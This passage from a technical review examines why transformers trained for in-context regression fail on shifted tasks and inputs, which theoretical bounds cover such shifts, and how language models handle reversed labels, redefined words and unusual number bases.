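As Naim and colleagues moved the query further from the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, whatever the context implied. They trace this partly to the final normalisation, just before a transformer produces its output. This step subtracts the mean from the vector that represents the query and divides the result by its standard deviation. A vector with 256 entries then has a length of at most √256 = 16. The network rescales and shifts this vector by learned amounts and computes the prediction from it, so no prediction can exceed some fixed number B, whatever the prompt. A straight line with a nonzero slope eventually exceeds any B, so such models cannot meet the distribution-independent standard.

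Normalisation layers inside the network do not have this effect, because their outputs are added to a running total that bypasses them, and large values can pass through it.

Predictions can level off well below the ceiling. In a variant with a more flexible input and output stage, predictions for straight lines levelled off at −0.39 and 0.15, although the same model had learned to produce answers of up to about 2 in either direction. A calculation by Naim and colleagues for a single, simplified attention layer suggests why. For a very large query x, the layer's output is approximately x·a + b, where only b depends on the values in the context. Normalisation divides this output by its overall size, so the contribution of b shrinks as x grows. The prediction then depends on the learned weights and the sign of x, but hardly at all on the examples.

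If the ceiling were the whole problem, a model without it should extrapolate. Naim and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They removed the final normalisation from a trained model. The error rose to 434 even on ordinary prompts, but this test is unfair, because the output stage had learned to read normalised vectors.
- They trained a new model without the final normalisation. It was excellent on ordinary prompts, with an error of 0.000004, yet its error at ten times the coefficient range was 36, compared with 27 for the standard model.

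Multiplying all labels in a prompt by the same factor multiplies the least-squares prediction by that factor too. In the same test, the predictions of both transformers, with and without the final normalisation, grew by much less. Since this happened even without the normalisation, the network was not computing the right answer internally and then limiting its size at the output.

#### Attention to few examples

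The other suspect is attention, the part of the network that brings information from the examples to the query. An attention head gives each position in the prompt a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. If the top score exceeds all others by Δ, the top position among n gets a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

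If the highest of 40 attention scores exceeds the next highest by 5, softmax gives that position at least 79% of the weight, leaving at most 21% for the other 39 combined. Each score is a product that involves the query, so a larger query can widen the gap.

Naim and colleagues measured the concentration by the effective context size, 1/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ are the weights. It equals the number of positions when all have equal weight, and 1 when a single position has all the weight. In the first layer of the model for straight lines, it fell to about 1.8 when queries came from nine times the training range. Two points determine a line, but estimating one reliably by averaging takes many more.

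Spreading the attention more evenly did not reduce the error. At ten times the coefficient range, dividing all attention scores by 2 in a trained model left the error at about 30, and stronger smoothing increased it. Models trained from scratch with smoother attention also had an error of 30, and four other kinds of attention gave errors between 28 and 38. Concentrated attention could still be what spoils predictions for distant queries, because these tests changed the coefficients, whereas the measurements of concentration changed the query.

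#### Why removing either does not cure the failure

Both mechanisms exist, but a model can fail outside its training range without either. A network that averaged summaries of the examples, with no attention or normalisation, had an error of 42 at ten times the training range of coefficients. Models are trained to predict accurately on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, and very different architectures can do that without learning a computation that also works for larger coefficients.

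The optimal predictor for a limited set of tasks can fail in a similar way. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, trained transformers on prompts whose weights came from a short list of vectors. The models tolerated inputs half or twice the usual size but were sensitive to rescaled weight vectors. The discrete Bayes predictor for the list was about as sensitive to rescaled weights, but less sensitive than the transformers to rescaled inputs.

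For Naim and colleagues' straight lines, suppose a predictor stays within the training range by replacing any coefficient above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. Its expected squared error would be 0.22 at twice the training range, 5.7 at five times and 32 at ten times. The transformer's errors of 0.04, 4.3 and 27 are lower but of the same order at the larger scales. The calculation shows that a prior confined to the training range would produce errors of about this size in any architecture, but it does not prove that the transformer limits its coefficients in this way.

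Results with wider training ranges support the same conclusion. When Naim and colleagues drew training inputs and coefficients from −5 to 5, the error stayed at or below 0.05 up to six times the original coefficient range and reached 1.6 at ten times. However, the error on the original range rose about a thousandfold, to 0.01. Training on −10 to 10 gave errors between 0.13 and 0.49. Training on −100 to 100 under the same procedure failed everywhere, with errors above 2,000. The researchers attribute this failure to the enormous variance of the labels, not to a limit of the architecture.

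Rescaling each prompt's labels to a standard size and undoing the rescaling afterwards reduced the error far from the training range but raised it to 0.10 on ordinary prompts.

One design kept its accuracy. A transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 numbers, and ridge regression then fits these numbers to the labels. The design's squared error rose from 0.0007 on ordinary prompts to 0.08 at ten times the coefficient range. Since labels ten times larger make squared errors a hundred times larger, the relative error hardly changed. The design works because ridge regression is built in and its predictions scale in proportion to the labels. Naim and colleagues point out that building it in requires knowing the right fitting method in advance.

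### An internal sign of unfamiliar prompts

A model returns a number for any prompt, so its output alone doesn't show when it is failing. Hill and colleagues looked for signs of failure inside the transformer they had trained on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. This transformer failed in the ten perpendicular directions. For each prompt, they collected the vectors that the network computes just before its output, one per input, and found the directions in which these vectors vary most.

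The two main directions were almost identical across prompts from the training subspace but varied across prompts from the perpendicular subspace. Hill and colleagues call the stable pair of directions a spectral signature. The output stage depends on this signature: the two main directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the vector that reads off the prediction on prompts from the training subspace, compared with 35% on prompts from the perpendicular subspace.

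They then used the signature to test whether a prompt was familiar. From a sample of familiar prompts, they estimated how closely the two directions match their usual positions and set a boundary meant to contain 95% of familiar cases. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside it, but only 19% from the perpendicular subspace did. For a second transformer, trained on inputs from all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%. The signature therefore reflects what a particular model was trained on, not a property of the perpendicular prompts themselves.

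The test would flag about four in five of the unfamiliar prompts in this experiment. But perpendicular inputs are an extreme change, and milder ones may be harder to detect. Prompts with a clearer signature also had lower error, but Hill and colleagues calculated this correlation over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. If so, it would not help predict errors within either group.

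### Do transformers run least squares internally?

Because transformers match least squares so closely on ordinary prompts, many researchers have proposed that they carry out least squares, or an iterative method such as gradient descent, as they process a prompt. The idea has theoretical support. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that one layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent exactly. Starting from zero, a step of size η gives the prediction

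(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x),

which is the linear layer's formula with A = ηI. The paper also reports that the weights of trained linear-attention models match this construction, up to changes that leave the predictions the same.

Least squares is harder to build from attention because it requires a division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a linear-attention network that still gives the exact solution for simple regression. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a normalisation layer performs the division, so normalisation can help with regression as well as limit it. In some cases, a small transformer trained in that study to reproduce least-squares estimates mainly used the proposed mechanism, alongside another that the researchers did not identify. They did not test the transformer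 on queries from outside the training distribution.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that the constructions throughout this line of research prove that some setting of the weights runs the algorithm, but not that training finds it. Standard transformers improve from layer to layer at rates that resemble iterative algorithms, but their architecture differs from that of the simplified models used in the proofs. A network may also be unable to learn a precise algorithm from data even if it can express it.

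Garg and colleagues also tested a full transformer on prompts whose inputs varied by different amounts in different directions, on noisy labels, and on contexts whose inputs all lay in one orthant, a region where each coordinate keeps the same sign. The error stayed close to that of least squares in most of these tests. A single linear layer with a stored matrix would have failed the first test, so the full model must adapt to the inputs in the prompt to some degree. Hill and colleagues think the model passed such tests because the tests changed the relation between the examples and the query more than the relation between training and test.

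The tests that the models failed are more informative when one compares them with what each algorithm would do.

| Change to the prompt | Least squares | Gradient descent with a fixed step size | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels multiplied by a constant | Prediction grows in proportion | Prediction grows in proportion | Prediction grows too little |
| Query far outside the training range | Prediction grows in proportion | Prediction grows in proportion | Prediction levels off |
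| All inputs three times larger | Correct | May diverge | Large errors |
| Inputs in directions absent from training | Correct | Treats all directions alike | Large errors |

The model's failure on larger inputs rules out exact least squares but not gradient descent, which also fails on them. The model's small remaining error on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out gradient descent either, because a limited number of steps would leave some error. Hill and colleagues treat the much lower error of least squares on ordinary prompts as evidence against the whole idea that the model runs such an algorithm, but it is evidence only against exact least squares.

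Changing the labels is a better test. Gradient descent that starts from zero produces a prediction proportional to the labels, whatever the step size and number of steps. When Naim and colleagues multiplied the labels, the inputs stayed the same and the problem became no harder for either algorithm, but the transformers' predictions did not grow in proportion. Their results from a model retrained without final normalisation also rule out the explanation that the network runs the algorithm correctly and only its output is limited.

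Defenders of the gradient descent explanation can replace plain gradient descent with a version that includes a correction learned from the training inputs, as in the linear layer. That would account for Hill and colleagues' result. If the training inputs had unit variance in ten directions and almost none in the other ten, the formula for A with 40 examples would give a multiplier of about 0.78 in the first ten directions and 4 in the rest. On a long prompt with inputs of ordinary size in the low-variance directions, the layer would predict four times the true value. Hill and colleagues ruled out one simple variant, in which the transformer runs least squares on the part of each input that lies in the training subspace, because the transformer's errors differed from that method's as they mixed in more of the perpendicular part.

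A learned correction still leaves the prediction proportional to the labels, so it cannot explain the label test. To explain that result, defenders have to say that the network's components only approximate the algorithm's multiplications and additions, and only for numbers of the size that occurred in training. This is plausible, since softmax attention and feed-forward layers have no exact multiplication, but it weakens the claim considerably. A network could approximate least squares on familiar prompts and do something else on others whether or not it contained anything like the algorithm, so predictions alone cannot show whether it does. They do show that the transformers tested here, which agreed with least squares on ordinary prompts, stopped agreeing with it on larger labels, distant queries or unfamiliar inputs.

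## When does theory guarantee correct predictions on shifted tasks?

Transformers can fail on prompts unlike those in training, but several theorems bound the error when the shift is small or when the training tasks covered the test tasks. The practical usefulness of these bounds depends on their assumptions about the model and the data.

### A bound proportional to the shift

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, prove one such limit for two kinds of model. Causal models predict each label from the examples before it, while masked models predict a hidden label from all the other examples. Let P be the distribution of training tasks and Q the distribution of test tasks. If the context is long enough to reveal the whole task, then

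|error on Q − error on P| ≤ C · W(P, Q).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1 with equal probability. The task y = x then has the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the task y = 1.5x has the points (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). Each point has to move by 0.5, so the two tasks are 0.5 apart. Now suppose the training tasks have slopes 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the test tasks have slopes 1.5 and 2.5 with equal probability. Moving slope 1 to 1.5 and slope 2 to 2.5 turns P into Q with the least movement, so W(P, Q) is also 0.5.

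The constant is C = L_loss · (L_f + √2 · max(1, L_f)). L_loss limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction or the answer, and it equals 1 for absolute error. L_f limits how fast the prediction can change with the context or the query. A model that is exact on slope 2 changes its prediction by 4 when the query moves from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, so its L_f is at least 2 and C is at least 4.8. Even with the smallest possible C, the bound allows an average error of 2.4 on the test tasks. Always answering zero gives an error of 2, so the bound is useless here. If the slopes had moved by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bound would be 0.24, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.55.

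The bound is much looser for deep networks because the limit on L_f is a product of factors, one for each layer. In Liu and colleagues' proof, each factor is (1 + L_ff)(1 + 2L_att), where L_ff and L_att limit the sensitivity of the layer's feed-forward and attention parts. If both are 1, each factor is 6, and the product over twelve layers is about two billion. The network's actual sensitivity may be far lower, but the proof doesn't establish this.

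A model that memorises tasks can also have a very large L_f. For example, the earlier model picks whichever of the slopes 3 and 5 is nearer to the slope implied by the context. When that implied slope rises past the midpoint, the model's prediction for the query 4 jumps from 12 to 20. The bound therefore allows such a model a large error even after a small shift.

The inequality holds for any predictor with a limited L_f, however badly it performs on P. Liu and colleagues therefore add a result for a model that minimises the training loss on T tasks with N examples each. On prompts with k examples from Q, its expected error exceeds that of the best model of its family by at most, up to constant factors,

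T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/(d+1)) + k^(−1/(d+1)) + 1/N + 2C · W(P, Q).

Here d is the number of inputs, and s measures the complexity of the distribution of training tasks. When d = 20, halving the term k^(−1/21) takes about two million times as many examples in the prompt, whereas least squares needs 20 examples to recover a noiseless linear rule. The terms shrink faster if the data lie on a surface of lower dimension. The theorem also requires inputs and labels to lie in a limited range, so it does not cover normally distributed ones.

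The bounds for masked and causal models are of the same order. In experiments, the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on linear rules, decision trees and small neural networks. Liu and colleagues used the same task distribution for training and testing, except in one test that added noise to the labels, so these experiments give little evidence about the transfer bound.

### Training tasks that cover the test tasks

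A large shift can be harmless if the training distribution contains many tasks like the new ones. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove this for functions of varying smoothness. A smooth function is easier to learn because it changes gradually, so each example gives more information about nearby inputs. The training tasks mix several levels of smoothness, and the test tasks have one of these levels, which the model must infer from the context.

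Their proof starts from a bound on the model's expected squared distance from the true function on test tasks:

error ≤ 4R · √( (χ² + 1) · Bayes gap ) + 2 · posterior error.

R limits the size of the true answers. The Bayes gap here refers to the training distribution, and the posterior error is the Bayes-optimal predictor's own error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more often tasks occur in testing than in training. For a finite set of tasks with training shares pᵢ and test shares qᵢ,

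χ² + 1 = Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ.

If every test prompt uses a task that made up 1% of training, χ² + 1 is 100, and the first part of the bound is multiplied by its square root, 10. If the task never occurred in training, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The training distribution therefore has to give weight to tasks near the test task. If it gives them little weight, errors on them hardly affect the Bayes gap. If it gives them none, even the Bayes-optimal predictor rules them out, as it did for tasks outside the spherical caps.

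The divergence can grow very quickly. For slopes with a standard normal distribution, shifting the mean by m gives χ² + 1 = exp(m²), which is about 2.7 for a shift of 1 and 8,100 for a shift of 3. Doubling the standard deviation makes χ² infinite, even though every slope remains possible under the training distribution, because very large slopes are too rare in training relative to the test. (Normal slopes fall outside the theorem, which requires bounded functions, but they show how demanding this measure is.)

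Ma and colleagues then show that a large enough transformer, trained on enough prompts, can make the Bayes gap as small as desired. This leaves the posterior error. For test functions of smoothness β with d inputs and k examples in the prompt, it falls at least as fast as

k^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With one input, ten times as many examples reduce this rate expression by a factor of 4.6 if β = 1 and 7.7 if β = 4. The transformer achieves the faster rate on smoother functions without being given β. The rate also improves when a function of many inputs depends on only a few linear combinations of them, because the number of combinations then replaces d in the formula.

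The guarantee holds for every test distribution that diverges from the training tasks of smoothness β by less than a chosen limit. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate, even one that knows the test distribution, if that distribution gives no task vastly more weight than training did.

In this setting, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution also works on new tasks, unlike the discrete Bayes predictor for a finite list. It works because every training prompt uses a fresh function from a source that covers the neighbourhood of each test function. A transformer can therefore reach the training optimum and still predict correctly on new tasks.

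The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, but it does not give the required network size or number of prompts. Both requirements grow with the permitted shift. Ma and colleagues say that further training may still help if the network is too small, the training data are insufficient, the shift is large, or the test tasks lie outside the range of the training distribution.

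One experiment tested a 24-layer transformer on functions of five inputs that depend on a single linear combination, with 30 examples per prompt and smoothness levels β of 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The transformer's error fell as smoothness rose and was similar with and without a shift. The logarithm of the error fell roughly linearly with 2β/(2β + 1), as the formula predicts if its constant factor is about the same at every smoothness level. This is only indirect evidence that the transformer adapts to smoothness, because the theorem describes how error falls as the number of examples grows, and the experiment kept that number fixed.

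### Heavier tails in training

One way to cover distant tasks is to train on a distribution with heavier tails, in which extreme tasks are more common. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that this helps under task shift but requires more training tasks. They use Student-t distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom ν decrease. With ν = ∞, the distribution is normal.

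The benefit comes from a theorem about the Bayes-optimal predictor. After k examples from a true task θ, the distance between that task and the tasks the predictor considers likely is, on average, at most a constant times

ln(1/π(θ)) / k,

plus terms of order (ln k)/k that hardly depend on the training distribution. Here π(θ) is the training density at the true task. The table gives ln(1/π(θ)) for a single weight θ, with both distributions scaled to variance 1.

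| True weight θ | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

At θ = 10, a model trained on the normal distribution would need about five times as many examples for this part of the bound to be equally small.

The drawback appears in a separate bound on the difference between the training error and the error on new tasks from the same source. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ and shrinks as 1/√T for T training tasks, but when δ is very small it also contains the factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the number of finite moments of the training distribution. For ν = 3, 5 and 10, q is 2, 4 and 9, so with δ = 0.0001 the factor is 100, 10 and 2.8. Compensating for a factor ten times larger takes a hundred times as many tasks. This comparison is rough because other constants in the bound also depend on q.

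Azizian and Hasan trained six-layer transformers on 8-dimensional linear tasks with 64 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew the training tasks' weights from Student-t distributions with ν = 3, 5, 10 or ∞ (the normal distribution), all with variance 1. They drew the test tasks from a normal distribution with its mean shifted by the same amount in every coordinate. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, training on the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, and training on the heavy-tailed distributions did better for large shifts. With a small fixed set of training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

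The trade-off was weaker when the task was to predict a random process that keeps returning towards a mean. Models trained on heavy-tailed distributions handled large shifts better on this task and remained competitive without a shift. In a third experiment, on processes with a long memory, the researchers varied how strongly each value depended on past values, instead of how heavy the tails were. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when the dependence was strongest but hardly changed it when the dependence was weakest.

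The theorem about the Bayes-optimal predictor does not fully explain the regression results. For normally distributed weights, that predictor is ridge regression. With 64 examples, shifting the mean of the weights by 3 in every coordinate would raise its expected error by only about 5%, and in the experiments its error also stayed constant as the shift grew. The transformers trained on normal weights did worse on shifted tasks because they no longer matched ridge regression there.

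Heavy tails may have helped by exposing the network to more large weights during training. A weight above 4 in absolute value occurs about once in 160 draws with ν = 3 and once in 16,000 with a normal distribution. However, Azizian and Hasan also changed the variance of the normal distribution, which alters how often large weights occur, and this affected errors only on unshifted tasks. The benefit may therefore depend on the shape of the tails and not just on the number of large weights.

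### Successes beyond classical methods and training shapes

Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, report that transformers match or outperform classical methods on linear rules with unusual weights, inputs or noise. They use "distribution shift" to mean a departure from the usual normal distributions, not a difference between training and test. For unusual inputs, they say they trained and tested each model on the same distribution. Their description suggests they did the same for weights and noise, so the results show success on new tasks but not on shifted ones.

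A model trained under such conditions can learn facts about the weights that the classical methods do not use. In one experiment, every weight came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so no weight was negative. The transformer beat least squares and ridge regression on prompts with up to about 30 examples. With no examples, ridge regression estimates each weight as 0, which gives an expected squared error of 2. Estimating each weight as 1, the mean, would halve this error. A version of ridge regression that shrinks weights towards 1 would be a fairer comparison, but the study does not include one. When the weight vector was drawn uniformly from a sphere, so no direction was more likely than another, the transformer only matched the classical methods.

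The comparisons with unusual noise have a similar problem. In one, the noise came from a gamma distribution with mean 2, and the transformer did better than the classical methods at every prompt length. But as Cao and colleagues describe them, those methods fit no constant term, so they cannot correct for noise that is positive on average. Even with the exact weights, predicting w·x would give an average absolute error of 2 on the noisy labels. Adding a constant of 1.68 would reduce this to 1.05, and a transformer can learn such a constant in training.

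The result for noise with extreme outliers is more impressive. The noise followed a Student-t distribution with ν = 2, which has infinite variance. The transformer improved with more examples, while least squares and ridge regression did not. It also beat regression that minimises absolute errors, a method less sensitive to outliers. But the transformer had apparently trained on this noise distribution, and the comparison included no method designed for it.

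The smile-shaped curve in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* tests a real shift from the training data, which contained the outline of a face and two eyes but no mouth. The test prompts contained only points from the mouth. The model had trained on only 1,000 sequences of 64 points. The paper also proves that a transformer, with some setting of its weights, can run a sampling method that would work for any set of context points. The method starts from a random point and moves it in small steps, using a weighted average of the context points, which softmax attention can compute exactly. The method gets its information about the shape only from the context, so it also works for unfamiliar shapes.

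The proof does not show that training finds these weights. The basic version of the method can also return points that are already in the context, which would look like success in a plot. The paper presents the smile as a qualitative test and doesn't measure how far the generated points lie from the context points, so the model may be partly copying the context points. The mouth lies inside the outline of the face, so the test did not involve the changes of scale on which transformers failed in regression.

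### Shifted inputs and attention

A guarantee for new tasks does not extend to new inputs. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the exact error of a one-layer transformer with softmax attention when the inputs change but the distribution of tasks stays the same. The training inputs are K perpendicular vectors of length 1, which appear equally often in every prompt. The labels are noiseless linear functions of the inputs, with standard normal weights. At test time, the inputs are a different set of K perpendicular vectors.

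The model predicts a weighted average of the labels in the context, and attention sets the weights. To be accurate, it must put nearly all the weight on examples whose input equals the query. If these get a total share a and each other input j gets a share aⱼ, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + Σⱼ aⱼ².

Let v̄ be the vector of length 1 that points along the average of the training inputs. For test inputs within the span of the training inputs, the trained model gives a context input u′ and a query u a score proportional to

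u′·u − (u′·v̄)(u·v̄).

The subtraction removes the component along v̄. All training inputs have the same component in that direction, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training stops when the correct input gets 90% of the attention. The error is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Rotating both inputs by 45° gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For the query (1, −1)/√2, the correct input still gets 90% of the attention. But (1, 1)/√2 is v̄, so when it is the query, both context inputs get a score of zero. The model then averages their labels, and the error rises to 0.5, even though the context contains the exact answer.

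Deng and colleagues prove that attention is also uniform for every query if the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs. They describe uniform attention as no better than random guessing. Its error is 1 − 1/K, compared with 1 for always answering zero and 0 for least squares. If the test inputs stay within the training span and their components along v̄ change only slightly, the error is of the same order as in training.

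Fine-tuning on the shifted inputs corrects these errors, but it can raise or lower the model's accuracy on the original inputs. In a simulation with two inputs, the researchers left one unchanged and rotated the other. Fine-tuning made the model less accurate on the original inputs when the rotation nearly reversed the second input, but more accurate when the rotation was smaller. The exact results cover only one layer, and the analysis of fine-tuning also assumes that each new input overlaps with only one original input.

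### What a practitioner can check

The guarantees depend on quantities that are often hard to measure.

| Result | Main requirements | What a practitioner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small Wasserstein distance and limited sensitivity to the prompt | An estimate of the distance from sample tasks, and a lower limit on the sensitivity |
| Ma and colleagues | Finite χ² and nearly optimal training | χ², if both task distributions are known |
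| Azizian and Hasan | Positive training density at the test task and a Bayes-optimal predictor | The density, if the training distribution is known |
| Deng and colleagues | One attention layer and inputs close to the training inputs | The similarity of the inputs |

Designers who generate their own training tasks know the distribution and can widen it or give it heavier tails before training. For a model trained on collected text, nobody has an explicit task distribution from which to calculate these quantities.

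Even if the training distribution is known, a sample of test tasks cannot prove that χ² is finite. If 300 sampled tasks all lie within the range of the training distribution, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of test tasks lie outside it, but any positive share outside makes χ² infinite. The bound also needs an upper limit on the sensitivity L_f, which is hard to get. Changing a prompt and observing the prediction gives only a lower limit, and calculating an upper limit from the weights of a deep network may give a number in the billions.

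The theorems also bound only the average error, so they do not guarantee a correct answer on any particular prompt. A practitioner can test the model on the prompt itself by hiding each example's label in turn and having the model predict it from the other examples, much as in masked training. If the errors are large even though the prompt has plenty of examples and little noise, the model cannot handle the task. Small errors are reassuring only for queries that resemble the examples.

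## Does the gap appear in language models and in-context predictors for real data?

Language models often do worse when a prompt changes a familiar rule, which resembles the gap in regression. Showing that the two are the same is hard because developers rarely publish a language model's training text, and nobody can list the tasks in it. Jiao, Lai and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) that much of the theory assumes training data built to teach in-context learning, such as regression prompts, whereas real training text has no such structure.

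Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence that a task is new. They change a rule the model has learned or choose a task that is rare in public data. Some instead train a model on data they generated themselves, so they know exactly what the training data contains.

### The mix of training tasks

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that in-context learning follows from the training objective. A language model's expected loss on a text is the sum of its expected losses at each position. At each position, this loss is at least the entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier tokens are known. The model reaches the minimum only if its predictions match the true probabilities at every position. If the statistics of the text do not depend on position, this entropy never rises as the context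 grows. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts later tokens at least as well as earlier ones. Riechers and colleagues call this fall in loss "in-context learning", which is broader than inferring a task from examples.

When the training text comes from several sources, part of the fall is due to the model working out which source produced the prompt. In one experiment, half the texts mention Mr. Dursley and the other half Mr. Wonka. Once a name has appeared, the trained model confidently predicts the same name after the next "Mr."

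The loss on one source also depends on the other sources in the training data. Riechers and colleagues show this with sequences of coin flips, where each sequence uses one coin from a fixed set. Suppose the set has three coins, which land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the model sees flips of the fair one. Before the first flip, the best prediction for heads is 1/2, and the expected loss is 0.693 nats. If the first flip is heads, the coin that favours heads becomes more likely, and the prediction rises to 7/12. The expected loss on the next flip of the fair coin then rises to 0.707, whereas it would stay at 0.693 for a model trained only on the fair coin. The loss falls again as further flips make the fair coin more likely. Transformers trained on such sequences followed the predicted curves.

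The same formula gives a lasting error for a coin outside the set, as with the discrete Bayes predictor. If the new coin lands heads nine times in ten, a model with the lowest training loss ends up predicting as if it were the 3/4 coin. As the number of flips grows, the model's expected loss approaches 0.398 nats, compared with 0.325 for a predictor given the coin's true bias. Riechers and colleagues limit their claims to prompts from the training distribution. Their argument also assumes that the model reaches the lowest loss, but transformers in regression predicted best on new tasks when they had not reached it.

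The argument suggests that in language models, familiar rules start with an advantage that examples must overcome. Suppose the usual meaning of a label is a million times as common in the training text as the reversed meaning, and each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the reversed meaning. After six examples the two meanings are equally likely, and after seven the reversed one is ten times as likely. Jiao and colleagues likewise describe examples as shifting probability towards the intended task. They criticise an earlier theory for leaving out that tasks start with unequal probabilities, and so implying that examples always reduce ambiguity.

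### Reversed labels and redefined words

In 2023, only the largest language models reliably followed examples with reversed sentiment labels, while smaller ones mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning. Newer results for small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models examples with every label reversed. The models gave the reversed label for 51.6% of IMDB film reviews and 52.6% of items in SST-2, another sentiment dataset. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so on average the models followed neither the usual rule nor the reversed one.

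*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success. The researchers changed the labels, for example by replacing "hate" with "non-hate" in a test with the labels "hate", "neutral" and "non-hate". All the models, including some with just over a billion parameters, learned the changed labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because this test measured whether examples improved performance, and a model can improve without following the new rule reliably.

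*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model adopted the reversed labels in a test on financial news with three labels, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. This is what one would expect if the examples had to outweigh the labels' familiar sentiment meanings, which arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" don't have.

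A prompt can also remove doubt about the task by stating the new rule outright. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and then asked it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. The instruction worked, but the model still gave 39% of the probability to other words.

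Redefinitions are harder to follow through a chain of reasoning. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested three frontier models on 30 problems about logic and digital circuits, many of which redefined an operator or a component. The models sometimes reverted to the standard meaning. The prompts stated the new definitions, so missing evidence cannot explain those errors. The problems were few and deliberately tricky, so the results don't show how often this failure would occur in ordinary use.

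### Arithmetic in an unusual base

Arithmetic in another base keeps the format of a familiar problem but changes the rule for carrying. In base 7, 25 + 34 is 62, because 5 + 4 is one seven and two units. In 2023, GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10. By 2025, the better models could solve short problems like these. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on a small set of number puzzles in different bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them, even when random tokens replaced the original symbols.

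Models still fail on some longer calculations. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. Each model attempted 50 problems of each kind, 32 times per problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts, the highest share among the four combinations of operation and base.

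A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters left 6% of the three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved, but 74% of the four-digit ones. A model that ignored the base would fail on nearly all the three-digit problems, since almost every one involves carrying. The DeepSeek model could evidently apply the base-7 rule, at least in some attempts, but not keep applying it through a longer calculation. Some long calculations may also have hit the limit of 10,240 tokens per answer.

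Counting a problem as solved after one success in 32 attempts is lenient, because a user who doesn't know the answer could not tell which attempt to trust. The smallest DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt, but 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. The same model never succeeded on base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

Language models also make errors in long calculations under the most familiar rule, base-10 arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two base-10 numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Mistakes in carrying and in lining up the digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. A low score on long base-7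 problems therefore does not by itself show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar rules. Showing one requires a comparison that changes only the base and keeps the operation and the number of digits fixed.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) applies a similar control to problems from the theory of computation, comparing problems it classes as seen with structurally similar unseen ones. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 scored 100% on factual questions and 84–90% on seen construction problems. Without prompts for step-by-step reasoning, they scored 21–59% on the unseen ones. The paper attributes the drop of 30 to 64 points to memorisation. That is the most likely explanation if the two sets are equally difficult, but similar structure does not guarantee this. Also, only the developers could confirm which problems were in the training text.

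### Programming languages with little public code

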